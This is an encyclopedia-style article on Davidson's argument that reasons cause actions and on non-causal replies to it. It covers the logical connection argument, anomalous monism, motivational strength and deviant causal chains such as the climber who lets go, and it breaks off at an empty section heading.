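# Davidson's challenge and non-causal accounts of acting for a reason

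## What it means to act for a reason

Davidson's challenge is a problem in the philosophy of action, the study of what actions are and how to explain them. It concerns the word "because" in sentences such as "She sold the car because she needed the money". In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, meaning that her reason explains the sale by having brought it about. He held that anyone who disagrees must say what else makes a reason the one a person acts on. Causalists accept his answer, and their view has been dominant for most of the time since. Non-causalists have tried to give a different answer.

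The difficulty comes up in quite ordinary life. On Monday Anna hoovers her house at seven in the morning because she will have no time later. She knows that the noise will annoy the inconsiderate man next door, and she counts this in favour of hoovering early, but it is not why she does it. On Tuesday she has the same two thoughts and hoovers at seven in order to annoy him. On both mornings she had a reason to do a thing and did it. Only on Tuesday did she do it for that reason. (Anna's case adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016).)

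Both of Anna's thoughts are motivating reasons, in the sense that each counts in favor of the action from her point of view, whether or not she acts on it. The one she acts on is her operative reason. Many philosophers use "motivating reason" only for the operative reason. That leaves no convenient name for the reason Anna has on Monday but does not act on, and the dispute is about how the two differ.

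People also use the word "reason" for things that need not move anyone. Philosophers call a consideration that really does count in favour of an action a normative reason. When Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful, he has no normative reason to do so, since she is faithful and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway. He still has a motivating reason, namely that Desdemona has been unfaithful, as he supposes. We can also correctly explain the killing by saying that he believes she has been unfaithful or, in an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, that he is jealous. His jealousy explains why he kills her, but he doesn't see it as counting in favour of killing her.

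A single fact can justify, motivate and explain an action. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity may be a good reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and may also be her reason for doing so. But a good reason for an action need not be the agent's reason for doing it, even if she is aware of it. A corrupt minister could know that the tax will reduce child obesity, yet introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

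### States of mind or facts

Davidson took an operative reason to be a pair of mental states. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), he said that whoever acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views, a sense of duty and passing fancies. He called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason, and he said that a reason "rationalizes" an action when it shows what the agent saw in it. "Rationalizes" here does not imply a false excuse. Othello's primary reason for killing Desdemona would be his wish to defend his honour together with his belief that killing her would do so.

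Other philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez, reply that reasons are facts rather than mental states. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) gives the example of watering plants at dusk. The gardener's reason is that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. She must be aware of this fact, but it does not follow that her awareness is her reason. Dancy argues more generally that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that good reasons are facts, which mental states are not. So if people only ever acted on mental states, nobody would ever act for a good reason. Defenders of mental states answer that a state need only have the right content, as when a belief that it is raining corresponds to the fact that it is raining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theirs is now the minority view.

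The majority have their own difficulty with Othello, because there was no fact of Desdemona's infidelity for him to act on. Some say his reason was a false proposition. Others, including Alvarez, say he had only an apparent reason, something he treated as a reason but that was not one.

Even if reasons are facts about water, the question whether reasons are causes remains, because, as Alvarez points out, the slogan "reasons are causes" combines two claims. One is that the reason is a mental state or event which causes the action, and the other is only that explanations which cite an agent's reason are causal explanations. The first looks false if reasons are not mental, but the second may still be true, and some philosophers hold it because of the same consideration that moved Davidson. Suppose a gardener knows all about evaporation but waters at dusk only because that is when she gets home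 from work. The fact about water was a reason she had, and she did what it favoured, but she did not do it for that reason. Whatever reasons are, something must distinguish her from a gardener who waters at dusk to save water.

### Causing and explaining

A causal relation holds between two events however anyone describes them, but whether a causal explanation succeeds depends on its wording. Davidson imagines a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* and a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. If the hurricane caused the catastrophe, then it is true that the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but saying so explains nothing to someone who has not seen the papers.

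A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. A man flips a switch, turning on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler that he is home. On Davidson's view, he has done one thing that can be described in several ways. His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. He had no reason for alerting the prowler, although the flipping and the alerting were the same event.

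Not everyone thinks the division between causing and explaining is so clean. Philosophers usually suppose that every causal explanation depends on a causal relation between particular things. Mendonça (2004), in *Explicação e Causação*, argues that this fails for explanations that cite negative facts. If a plant died because nobody watered it, it is hard to identify an event that caused its death. Such cases are a real problem for a general theory of causal explanation. They are less of a problem for the claim that matters for reasons, which is that a condition on explaining something well need not be a condition on causing it.

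### The consensus before 1963

Davidson called his own position ancient and commonsensical, with some historical justification. From Descartes onwards, most philosophers took a voluntary action to be a bodily movement caused by an act of will, or "volition". Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, describes how this view lost its influence in the mid-twentieth century. Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that any one element is present in all voluntary acts and absent from involuntary ones. He thought a movement is voluntary because of its surroundings and what the agent is able to do, such as stop when asked or say in advance, without observing herself, what she will do. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), added a regress argument. If volitions make actions voluntary and are themselves voluntary, then each volition needs another to cause it, without end.

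A related debate, about how to explain actions rather than what they are, came from the philosophy of history, where Wilhelm Dilthey had written that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". In the late 1950s several philosophers developed this idea along Wittgensteinian lines. William Dray held that to explain what a historical figure did is to show that it was appropriate on the occasion. Peter Winch held that acting on a reason is like following a rule, so understanding an action requires knowing the norms of the society in which it took place. G. E. M. Anscombe, whose account begins from the agent's answer to the question "Why?", also rejected the view that intentional actions are explained by causes and natural laws.

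Much of this work appeared in *Studies in Philosophical Psychology*, a series of short red volumes edited by R. F. Holland, and Davidson later spoke of a "neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books". Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, complains that the phrase lumps together people who disagreed. R. S. Peters, for example, accepted that motives can explain behaviour causally and denied only that the agent's own reasons can. But there was a good deal of agreement about the agent's own reasons. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013), in *Reasons, Actions, and the Will*, say that many philosophers in 1963 would have denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

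One argument for this view, which Davidson traces to Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books*, is about knowledge. According to this argument, people learn that one thing causes another by induction, from seeing that things of the first kind are regularly followed by things of the second. But Anna can know why she is hoovering without having observed any such pattern on past mornings. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré made a similar point about laws. They thought that ordinary causal statements imply generalisations, but that saying a man did something because another person threatened him does not imply that he, or anyone else, would do it again in the same circumstances.

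The argument that became most famous was a different one, and it belongs to the followers more than to the master. Queloz thinks that it and its relatives have overshadowed what Wittgenstein himself had to say. Philosophers call it the logical connection argument, and its best-known source is A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961), one of the red books. In outline it says that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, that a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains, and that a reason is therefore not a cause. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning more fully. Simplified a little, it runs:

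1. If one thing causes another, the two are distinct existences, so that it is conceivable for either to occur without the other.
2. If they are distinct in this way, it must be possible to describe the cause without mentioning the effect.
3. Nobody can describe a desire or a volition without mentioning the action that it is a desire or a volition to perform.
4. So the desire and the action are not distinct existences, and the desire does not cause the action.

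Melden started from David Hume's claim that cause and effect are as separate from each other as any two things in nature. An ordinary cause can be described without mentioning its effect. When a spark explodes a mixture of petrol vapour and air, one can say where the spark was, how hot it was and how long it lasted, and leave out the explosion. But if all that anyone can say about the volition that supposedly moves a muscle is that it produces the movement, then to call it the cause of the movement is only to say that "the thing that produces B produces B". More can be said about a desire, but Melden thought that it could not be a cause of the action either, because if one describes the desire to raise one's arm without mentioning raising one's arm, it is no longer clear which desire is meant.

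Cam finds that Melden states the requirement in the second step differently in different places. Sometimes he requires only that one can describe the cause in some way other than as "the cause of" its effect. Sometimes the description must not refer to the effect at all, and sometimes it must identify the cause by its intrinsic properties. The first requirement is the most plausible, but a desire to raise one's arm meets it, since "a desire to raise one's arm" is already such a description. To exclude desires, Melden needs one of the stronger requirements, and it is much less obvious that every cause must meet those. Davidson would also object to this step because it moves from things to descriptions of things.

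Melden has another version, which doesn't rely on claims about what one can and cannot describe. A driver approaching a turn raises his arm and, when asked for his motive, says that he was signalling. On Melden's view, the driver has said more fully what he was doing, rather than reporting an earlier event inside him that made his arm go up. Raising his arm in that situation was letting other people know that he was about to turn. These are two descriptions of one event, whereas a cause and its effect would have to be two events.

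Reviewing *Free Action* in 1962, Annette Baier (then publishing as Stoop) objected that Melden had never said precisely what he meant by a Humean cause, so nobody could tell whether a logical connection rules one out. Georg Henrik von Wright, who was on Melden's side, later called defenders of the logical connection argument "substantially right" but conceded that perhaps none of them had yet presented it convincingly. Sandis finds more promise in the positive half of the view, that giving someone's reason means putting the action in a setting of rules and practices where it makes sense.

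When Davidson published his paper, the neo-Wittgensteinians "seemed to be winning the day", as the philosopher Geert Keil puts it. Davidson granted them that a reason makes sense of an action by placing it in a larger pattern. His objection started from cases like Anna's, where a reason that makes sense of what someone did may not be the reason she did it.

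## One action, two sufficient reasons: Davidson's argument for causes

A man exercises. He wants to lose weight, and he thinks that exercise will help him do it. It is tempting to conclude that he exercises because he wants to lose weight, but these facts don't establish that. He may be training for a race, or hoping to impress someone at the gym, and not be thinking about his weight at all. Davidson wanted to know what else must be true before the "and" in "He exercised and he wanted to lose weight" can become a "because". His answer has two parts, which he labelled C1 and C2:

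- C1. Something is a primary reason why a person performed an action, under a certain description, only if it consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that this action, under that description, has the property.
- C2. A primary reason for an action is its cause.

The exerciser's wish and belief meet C1, with the relevant property being that of helping him lose weight. C1 mentions descriptions because of cases like the man who alerts a prowler by flipping a switch. A reason that meets C1 also justifies the action in a weak sense, which Davidson called "somewhat anaemic", since there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. According to Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, many of Davidson's opponents could agree with him up to this point but would not add a further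 condition to C1.

Melden's example of the driver shows why Davidson did not stop there. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. Perhaps that is enough for him to count as having signalled, but it does not tell us why he raised his arm. He could have been waving to a friend on the pavement. We could add that he raised it in order to signal, but that would assume the relation between reason and action that we set out to understand. Davidson granted the point about larger patterns, but a cause and its effect also form a pattern, and one that explains the effect in a way we understand as well as any. He thought that if reasons and actions form some other explanatory pattern, his opponents should identify it.

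### Amelie's trip

In an example from Capraru's *Why are people often rational?*, Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago. She could meet Carol there, and she could meet Steve. She goes only to meet Carol. Either reason would be enough to make sense of the trip, because she wants to see both people and believes that going would let her do so. C1 is therefore true of both reasons, and the Carol reason fits the trip no better than the Steve reason does. Capraru uses the term "reason selector" for whatever relation the trip has to the Carol reason but not to the Steve reason.

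With Amelie in place of the exerciser, Davidson's argument runs as follows:

1. Amelie has two reasons for travelling to Chicago, and she travels for only one of them.
2. Both reasons meet C1, since each makes the trip reasonable from her point of view.
3. So something other than meeting C1 makes one of them her operative reason.
4. If the Carol reason caused her to travel and the Steve reason did not, that would account for the difference.
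5. Nobody has a better account of the difference.
6. So, probably, her operative reason is the one that caused her to travel.

The first three steps are close to a deduction. The rest is an inference to the best explanation, as both Kietzmann and Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, point out. A doctor reasons the same way when she chooses the diagnosis that best accounts for the symptoms, out of those she can think of. The strength of such an inference depends on how weak the competing explanations are. Davidson acknowledged this, recommending his causal scheme only "failing a satisfactory alternative". That is why people call his argument a challenge rather than a proof. Step 5 would become false as soon as someone found a good enough alternative.

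Some philosophers think this has already happened. Capraru is one of them, but he is still a causalist, so he defends causalism with a different argument, based on the fact that people so often do what they have reason to do. For a long time, though, most philosophers accepted step 5. Candlish and Damnjanovic observe in *Reasons, actions, and the will* that many now regard causalism as an obvious truth. The argument also changed the place of the philosophy of action within philosophy. *Reasons and Causes*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection marking the paper's fiftieth anniversary, reports the editors' view that the subject belonged with the philosophy of social science before Davidson and moved towards the philosophy of mind after him.

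Even with step 5, the conclusion falls short of a definition of acting for a reason. Davidson says in a footnote that C1 and C2 are not jointly sufficient. Speaks (2004) writes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's paper gives only necessary conditions: if someone acts for a reason, a suitable attitude and belief caused the action. The converse can fail because a reason may cause the very behaviour it favours through a deviant causal chain, so that the agent does not act for that reason.

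The argument also gives no method for finding out which reason was operative. Queloz separates the epistemic challenge of telling which reason someone acted on from the metaphysical challenge of saying what makes it the case that she acted on it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, a person turns on the television because he is lonely and wants company. He also has the reason that he wants to watch his favourite show, and he might well mention the show if someone asked him. In an example of Davidson's, you poison Charles, whom you want to save from pain and also want out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. On the causal account, you would be wrong about which motive caused the poisoning, but you could accept the whole account and still not know which one did.

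### What does the causing

Davidson considers the objection that reasons are the wrong kind of thing to be causes, because primary reasons consist of attitudes and beliefs. These are states that can last for years, whereas causes are usually events. He replies that people often cite states as causes, as when they say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect or a plate broke because it had a crack. Such explanations assume that some event triggered the result, but for actions there is often an obvious candidate. The driver noticed his turn coming up, and Amelie, who may have wanted to see Carol for years, learned that Carol would be in Chicago. Melden had demanded a single event common to all cases in which people raise their arms intentionally. Davidson admits that there isn't one, but there is no single event common to all bridge collapses either.

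Sometimes people can't say why they acted just when they did. Davidson compares them to investigators who have found the defect in a bridge and are sure that something triggered its collapse, but don't know what. Kietzmann objects to this confidence. On his reading, C2 is mainly a claim about explanation: a pro attitude helps to explain an action much as the solubility of a sugar cube helps to explain its dissolving. But Davidson also thinks that every such explanation requires an event that is associated with the attitude and causally related to the action. Kietzmann finds no reason to believe in these events apart from C2, which he thinks we accept because of the challenge. His objection seems right for cases where nothing noticeable happened before the action, but it is too strong for the driver, who would presumably have kept both hands on the wheel if he hadn't noticed the turn.

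Some causalists do not require reasons themselves to be causes. Brian McLaughlin, whose views Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes, holds that the mental states we cite as reasons are dispositions, and that the cause of an action is whatever underlies the disposition. Explanations by reasons are then causal even though reasons are not causes. Queloz reaches a similar position by holding that these explanations are causal because they cite features of a person associated with events that cause the action. Alfred Mele adds that causalism could survive even if Davidson was wrong about what reasons are, since an adequate explanation might cite states of mind, the brain states that realise them, or facts about what the agent believes and wants. All three proposals leave Amelie's case much as it was, because something connected with Carol must still have a causal role in the trip that nothing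 connected with Steve has.

### One event, many descriptions

The logical connection argument was supposed to rule out any such causal role, on the ground that a desire is not distinct from the action it is a desire to perform. Davidson replies that causes and effects are events, while logical connections hold between descriptions of them. Suppose A caused B. Then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and "The cause of B caused B" is true simply because of what the words mean, but this doesn't show that A didn't cause B.

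The same distinction answers Melden's other version of the argument, about the driver. Davidson agrees that the arm-raising and the signalling are one event under two descriptions. But he holds that the cause of the arm-raising was the driver's wanting to signal, which is distinct from the signalling. We often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. When we call an injury a burn, we say something about what caused it without confusing the injury with the fire. Similarly, in Speaks's example, we can describe a patient's pain as the event that the dentist's drilling caused without supposing that the pain is the drilling.

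Davidson also thinks the logical connection is weaker than it appears. When a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, it is hard to find any logical relation between "flipping the switch" and "wanting to turn on the light". Davidson calls the apparent relation between "turning on the light" and "wanting to turn on the light" grammatical. Both phrases share the same words, but the man may want to turn on the light and fail to, or turn it on without wanting to.

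An opponent could try to tighten the connection between reason and action by defining wanting the light on as being such that one will do anything one believes will turn it on. Then the man's want and belief would entail that he flipped the switch, just as "It is water-soluble and was placed in water" entails "It dissolved". Davidson answers that even this would be an explanation. "Placing it in water caused it to dissolve" does not entail that the thing is water-soluble, so mentioning its solubility adds something, although we would learn more from hearing about its crystalline structure. Desires also differ from solubility because a single test defines solubility, whereas a desire also shows itself in feelings and in actions for which it is not the reason. Someone who wants to see Carol will be glad to get a letter from her, even if they never buy a ticket to visit her.

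I think these replies work against the argument as Melden gave it, but they are entirely defensive. Even if reasons can be causes, Melden could still be right that they are not. The positive case for C2 comes from examples like Amelie's.

### Causes without laws of action

Hart and Honoré objected that ordinary causal statements imply generalisations, whereas saying that a man acted because of a threat does not. A common response is that rough laws describe how people react to threats, and that psychologists could gradually improve these laws. Davidson calls this suggestion "delusive". The reason we later give for an action was often only one of many considerations at the time. However carefully we refine a generalisation about what people with a certain desire do, it will not show how a particular person weighed that desire against all the others.

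In his own response, Davidson distinguishes two readings of David Hume's claim that causes and effects fall under laws. On the stronger reading, "A caused B" implies a particular law that uses the same terms we used to describe A and B. On the weaker reading, it implies only that some law covers the two events under some descriptions, which we may not know. Davidson accepts only the weaker reading. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain of what broke it, although neither she nor perhaps anyone else could state a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. If we had that law, it would use quite different concepts. Similarly, there may be a law that covers Amelie's wish and her trip, but it may belong to neurology or physics, and we have no reason to expect it to mention friends or Chicago.

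In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson developed this idea into a general theory of the mind, which he called anomalous monism. He starts from three claims:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
2. Where one event causes another, there are descriptions of the two under which a strict law covers them.
3. There are no strict laws about events described in mental terms.

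Kietzmann explains that a strict law applies universally, without reference to particular things, places or times, and without qualifications such as "other things being equal". If all three claims are true, a mental event that causes a physical one must also have a physical description under which a strict law applies to it, which makes it a physical event too. The theory is a monism because there is only one kind of event, and it is anomalous because there are no strict laws of the mental.

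Claim 3 is the surprising one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Davidson's remark that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. This looks a bit like a law about how fast a body falls in a vacuum, except that a physicist can check beforehand whether there is a vacuum and correct for the air if there isn't. We can't tell whether another desire overrides the man's desire for the omelette without forming a view of his other beliefs and desires, and what he does next is part of our evidence about those.

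The theory raised a new problem. If a strict law covers Amelie's wish only under a physical description, perhaps the wish gets her to Chicago only because of what is happening in her brain, and it makes no difference that it is a wish to see Carol. In the anniversary collection, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Daniel Hutto argues that Davidson must therefore either reduce the mental to the physical or give up causalism, unless explanations by reasons are causal in a different way from those of the natural sciences. John Heil thinks the problem rests on a misreading. For Davidson, "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing an event, not two sets of properties that might compete as causes. If Heil is right, step 4 of the argument is safe, because it requires only that one of Amelie's reasons caused the trip and the other did not. But his reply is less helpful in explaining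 why it matters what the wish was for.

The weak reading of Hume also gives Davidson an answer to the argument from knowledge, which was that people know their own reasons without induction, so those reasons cannot be causes. He says you can know that one event caused another without knowing the relevant law, as long as you know there is one, and a single case may be enough to persuade you of that. Speaks accepts that a person might know a cause without induction, but he thinks Davidson does nothing to explain how she could know the causes of her own actions this way.

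### Three forms of causalism

So far "causalism" has stood for a single view. Capraru finds three in Davidson's work:

- Basic causalism: the reasons for which people act cause their actions.
- Essential causalism: a reason is operative in virtue of causing the action. In Capraru's terms, the reason selector is causation.
- Conceptual causalism: the idea of a cause is part of the concept of acting for a reason.

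Basic causalism can be true even if essential causalism is false. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but having kidneys is not what makes it an animal with a heart. In the same way, Amelie's wish to see Carol may have caused the trip, while something else, perhaps the intention with which she travelled, makes that wish her reason for going. Essential causalism also does not require conceptual causalism. Being H2O makes something water, but people had the concept of water long before anyone knew any chemistry.

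Amelie's case concerns what distinguishes the reason she acted on from her other reason. If the argument succeeds, it supports essential causalism. It also supports basic causalism, because if a reason is operative in virtue of causing the action, every operative reason causes an action. It gives less support to conceptual causalism. One could agree that causation is in fact what distinguishes the Carol reason, but deny that people who say "She went to see Carol" are saying anything about causes. If the argument fails because someone finds a better, non-causal way to distinguish the two reasons, essential causalism faces a serious objection. Basic causalism may still be true, because meeting Davidson's challenge in this way does not show that reasons do not cause actions.

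### Is it a matter of strength?

Dickenson's dissertation, *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), attacks the argument at step 4. Dickenson agrees that the dispute depends on cases in which someone acts on one reason rather than another, and thinks the contrast itself needs explaining: why does Amelie travel for Carol rather than for Steve? Saying that the Carol reason caused the trip and the Steve reason didn't explains little, because both reasons were there and both favoured going, so we still need to know why only one of them was a cause. Dickenson thinks that a causalist has to add that the Carol reason had more motivational strength. But non-causalists can also say that some reasons are stronger than others, and can explain the contrast by saying that Amelie acted on the stronger reason, without mentioning causes. The side with the better theory of motivational strength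 would then have the better theory of action. Dickenson finds the standard theories of strength unsatisfactory, including the causal ones, and prefers a version of interpretationism, which is roughly the view that what a person wants and believes depends on how best to interpret her behaviour as a whole.

A causalist should reply that C2 answers only the question of what makes Carol the reason for Amelie's trip. Why the wish to see Carol won out is a separate question. Suppose, by analogy, that two boys throw stones at a window and only Tom's stone hits it. Tom broke the window because his stone caused it to break. We can be sure that he broke it without knowing how aim and wind made his stone hit and the other miss.

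Using strength to select the reason also raises a difficulty. Amelie might have travelled to see both friends, with Carol as the greater attraction, or she might have travelled to see Carol alone. The Carol reason is stronger in both cases, so its greater strength can't distinguish them. A causalist can say that both reasons contributed to the trip in one case and only one did in the other. "Stronger" is also ambiguous. In an essay on weakness of will, Davidson argues that the reason which is strongest as a cause need not be the one the agent considers best. Amelie may believe that Steve, who has been ill, is the better reason for going, even though the thought of Carol is what moves her to go. If the stronger reason is the one she rates more highly, strength selects the wrong reason. If it is the one that did more to move her, it sounds very much like a cause, and the non-causalist has to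 explain why it isn't one. Interpretationism is a serious attempt to do that, so this reply doesn't refute Dickenson. Causalists need an account of strength too. Davidson conceded that any serious theory for predicting actions from reasons would need some way to measure the relative force of an agent's desires and beliefs, which he did not have.

### Does anyone act on only one reason?

The philosopher George Botterill doubts step 1. He, too, takes Davidson's argument to be an inference to the best explanation, but he questions whether there is anything for it to explain. People do say things like "I did it because of this, and not because of that", often sincerely. But Botterill thinks they are reporting their conscious reasoning, and such reports have no special authority about what motivated them. Even if Amelie thought only of Carol when she booked her ticket, her wish to see Steve may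 also have motivated her. If we can never be confident that someone acted on just one of two reasons, the case on which Davidson's argument rests looks doubtful.

Causalists can accept much of this. Davidson already allowed that you might be wrong about why you poisoned Charles. If people can be mistaken about what motivated them, there is a fact about what motivated them, and it is natural to think of that fact as causal. So Botterill's doubt bears on the epistemic challenge much more than on the metaphysical one.

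The argument needs only a person who has a reason for what she does and doesn't act on it; she needn't consciously choose between two reasons. For example, a man who has walked to work for twenty years might hear from his doctor on Monday that walking is good for his heart, and set off as usual on Tuesday without thinking of the doctor. His new reason to walk may already be playing some part, but it would be odd to insist that it must be. Yet anyone who wants to rule out all cases of this kind has to insist on something similar for every action and every reason, namely that whatever counts in favour of what a person does, from her point of view, helps to bring it about. Most ordinary actions have many things in their favour, so this seems much harder to believe than step 1.

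Botterill's doubt has force against anyone who treats cases like Amelie's as observations. Capraru can stipulate that Amelie travels only to see Carol, but with a real traveller, the hardest part to establish would be that she acted for that reason alone.

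## The climber who lets go: reasons that cause behaviour in the wrong way

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hold loosens and the man falls. He did not choose to let go or do it intentionally. Davidson tells this story in *Freedom to Act* (1973), and it has become the standard example of a deviant causal chain.

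The climber's reason passes both of Davidson's tests from 1963, and yet it is not a reason for which he acts:

1. He has a pro attitude towards anything that would relieve him of the weight and danger, and he believes that loosening his hold would do so. This is what C1 requires.
2. The attitude and the belief cause his hold to loosen, which is what C2 requires.
3. He does not loosen his hold in order to be rid of the weight, or for any other reason. His hands slip.

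Davidson gains little from the fact that C1 and C2 are about actions and a slip of the hands is not one. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, a bodily movement is an action only if it is intentional under some description, and a causalist hopes to say what makes it intentional by citing its causes. If having the right reasons as causes were enough to make a movement intentional, the climber's slip would be an action.

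Something similar could happen to Amelie. Suppose she is still making up her mind about Chicago when the thought of seeing Steve makes her hand jump, and she clicks on "buy". Her wish to see Steve has caused the purchase, but she did not buy the ticket for that reason. So being a cause can't be all that distinguishes an operative reason from the others. The case is compatible with basic causalism, since it doesn't suggest that people ever act on reasons that are not causes. But essential causalists need to amend their view and claim that a reason is operative in virtue of causing the action in the right way.

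According to Brewer (1995), in *Mental causation*, the climber's reason works in the wrong way because his thoughts cause him to let go, but the fact that they also give him a reason to let go is causally irrelevant. Had he suddenly realised that the man on the rope was his brother, the shock might have loosened his grip in the same way, although that thought would have been a reason to hold on.

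### Before and after the movement

Davidson borrows another example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman's reasons caused the shot and the shot caused the death, yet he does not seem to have killed his victim intentionally.

The gunman's causal chain goes astray after he has moved his finger, whereas the climber's goes astray before his hands move. Philosophers call the climber's kind of case primary or basic deviance, and the gunman's secondary or non-basic. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, separates them by asking whether the person did anything intentionally. The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his victim, while the climber did nothing intentionally. This distinction doesn't depend on whether the chain goes astray inside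 or outside the body. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a useless drug, and hurts himself so much with the needle that he vomits and feels better. The chain goes astray inside his body, but the deviance is secondary, like the gunman's, because he intentionally gave himself an injection.

The obvious remedy for cases like the gunman's is to require that events go according to plan. David Armstrong proposed that they must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning, in which he pulls the trigger, the gun fires, and the bullet hits and kills the victim. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser likewise require that the agent follow a plan contained in his intention. The gunman's case fails this requirement because his plan didn't include the pigs. But as Keil points out, hardly anything we do goes exactly as we expected, and our plans leave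 out most of the details, so we also need to know which departures matter.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that matching the plan is not enough, however detailed the plan is. Ian means to kill Jen with a bullet through the forehead. He fires, and the bullet travels exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway and steers it the rest of the way. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen, because Ian did not control the bullet.

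The example works against a plan condition on its own, but Mele and Moser's full definition also requires either that the actual process be close to what the agent's evidence made likely, or that the agent succeed through a reliable skill. Ian seems to meet neither requirement. No marksman can steer a bullet once it has left the gun, so the problem can't quite be a lack of control over the bullet. A good marksman has the skill to make it go where he aims. The gunman and Ian both get what they want by luck, and a causalist can reasonably hope to exclude such luck by requiring skill. The climber is a more serious problem because his skill plays no part in his letting go.

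### Must the cause be immediate?

A causalist might try to solve the problem by adding another mental state between the climber's reasons and the loosening of his hold. Davidson considers requiring that the belief and the want cause him to want to loosen his hold, but answers that we would still have to ask how they caused this new want and how it caused the loosening. Adding an intention doesn't solve the problem either. As Keil notes, the climber could form the intention to let go immediately, and forming it could make him lose control of his hands.

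Most repairs therefore concern the route from the intention to the movement. A harder case for them is a variant of Di Nucci's, with the superhero earlier in the chain. The climber calmly intends to open his hand. The superhero reads his mind, blocks the nerves in his arm, and opens his fingers exactly as he intends. The superhero seems to have dropped the man on the rope, although the climber wanted and intended this.

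Mele suggests that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. This excludes both the nervous climber, whose intention loosens his hold only by way of his nerves, and the climber with the superhero. But it may also exclude most ordinary actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes an objection based on the fact that a person's muscles contract before her arm moves. On Davidson's account, contracting the muscles is itself an action, because it is intentional under the description "doing something that causes the arm to move". Her intention therefore moves her arm only by way of an earlier action, so ordinary arm movements fail Mele's test.

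One option is to adopt Jennifer Hornsby's view that moving one's arm is an inner event of trying, which causes the arm's movement. An intention could then be the immediate cause of the trying, but this account of action is controversial. The other option is to allow some intermediate steps, but then we need to know why contracting muscles are acceptable and a fit of nerves is not. Suppose an electronic implant carried signals past a damaged nerve in the climber's arm. It would come between his intention and his fingers just as the superhero does, yet he would surely be opening his own hand.

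Could physiologists tell us which steps are acceptable? Alvin Goldman thought it unfair to expect a philosopher to describe the normal route from wants to movements, since that takes detailed knowledge of the nervous system. Mele imagines agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything outside interferes with the normal process. These agents could never drop anyone the way the climber does, but Mele leaves open whether humans are built like this. Keil replies that there is no distinction in nature between right and wrong ways of bringing something about. He compares the wrong ways to a medicine's side effects, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them.

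Keil's comparison goes a little too far. Physiologists may well find that one process occurs when people open their hands and another when their hands slip from fright. But before they could look for the difference, they would have to sort the cases into actions and accidents on some other ground. Their findings would describe how human beings manage to act without explaining what makes something an action. The same caution applies to newer proposals that locate the fault in the agent's attention or in the fine control of movement. *The Problem of Causal Deviance* (2025) reports that one of these, which appeals to low-level states called motor representations, is widely disputed.

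### Must the movement fit what the agent intends?

Markus Schlosser's repair appeals to the content of the agent's mental states. He argues that when someone acts for a reason, her reason causes her movement because of what it is a reason for. The climber's reason causes only nervousness, which has no such content, and the nervousness loosens his hold.

Di Nucci objects that content matters in the climber's case too. The climber became nervous because he was thinking of dropping someone. If he had been looking forward to a drink after the climb, he would have held on. This is right, but it only shows that Schlosser's condition needs tightening. A frightening thought has its effect because it is frightening, whatever action it favours. Di Nucci grants that the climber does not let go in the light of his reason, in the way that a person boils a kettle in the light of wanting tea. But he complains,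 with some justification, that saying so merely restates the difference between deviant and normal cases.

Other causalists, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, refine the condition by requiring the movement to be sensitive to details of the situation. Someone letting go on purpose would have opened his fingers wider if the rope had been stickier. If he had noticed that a safety latch joined the rope to his hips, he would have dealt with that too. The nervous climber's hands would have slipped in the same way regardless. This insensitivity is probably the best explanation of why he doesn't let go intentionally.

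The sensitivity requirement can't demand a match in every detail, since people who kick a ball have no intention about most of what their legs do. It also has trouble with the superhero, who opens the climber's fingers how and when the climber intends, and would have opened them more slowly if the climber had intended that. The climber's movement is perfectly sensitive to his intention, but he doesn't seem to be the one who makes it. Causalists could add that the sensitivity must not depend on another person's choices. That gives the right answer and still allows for the implant, but it looks ad hoc.

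### Guidance

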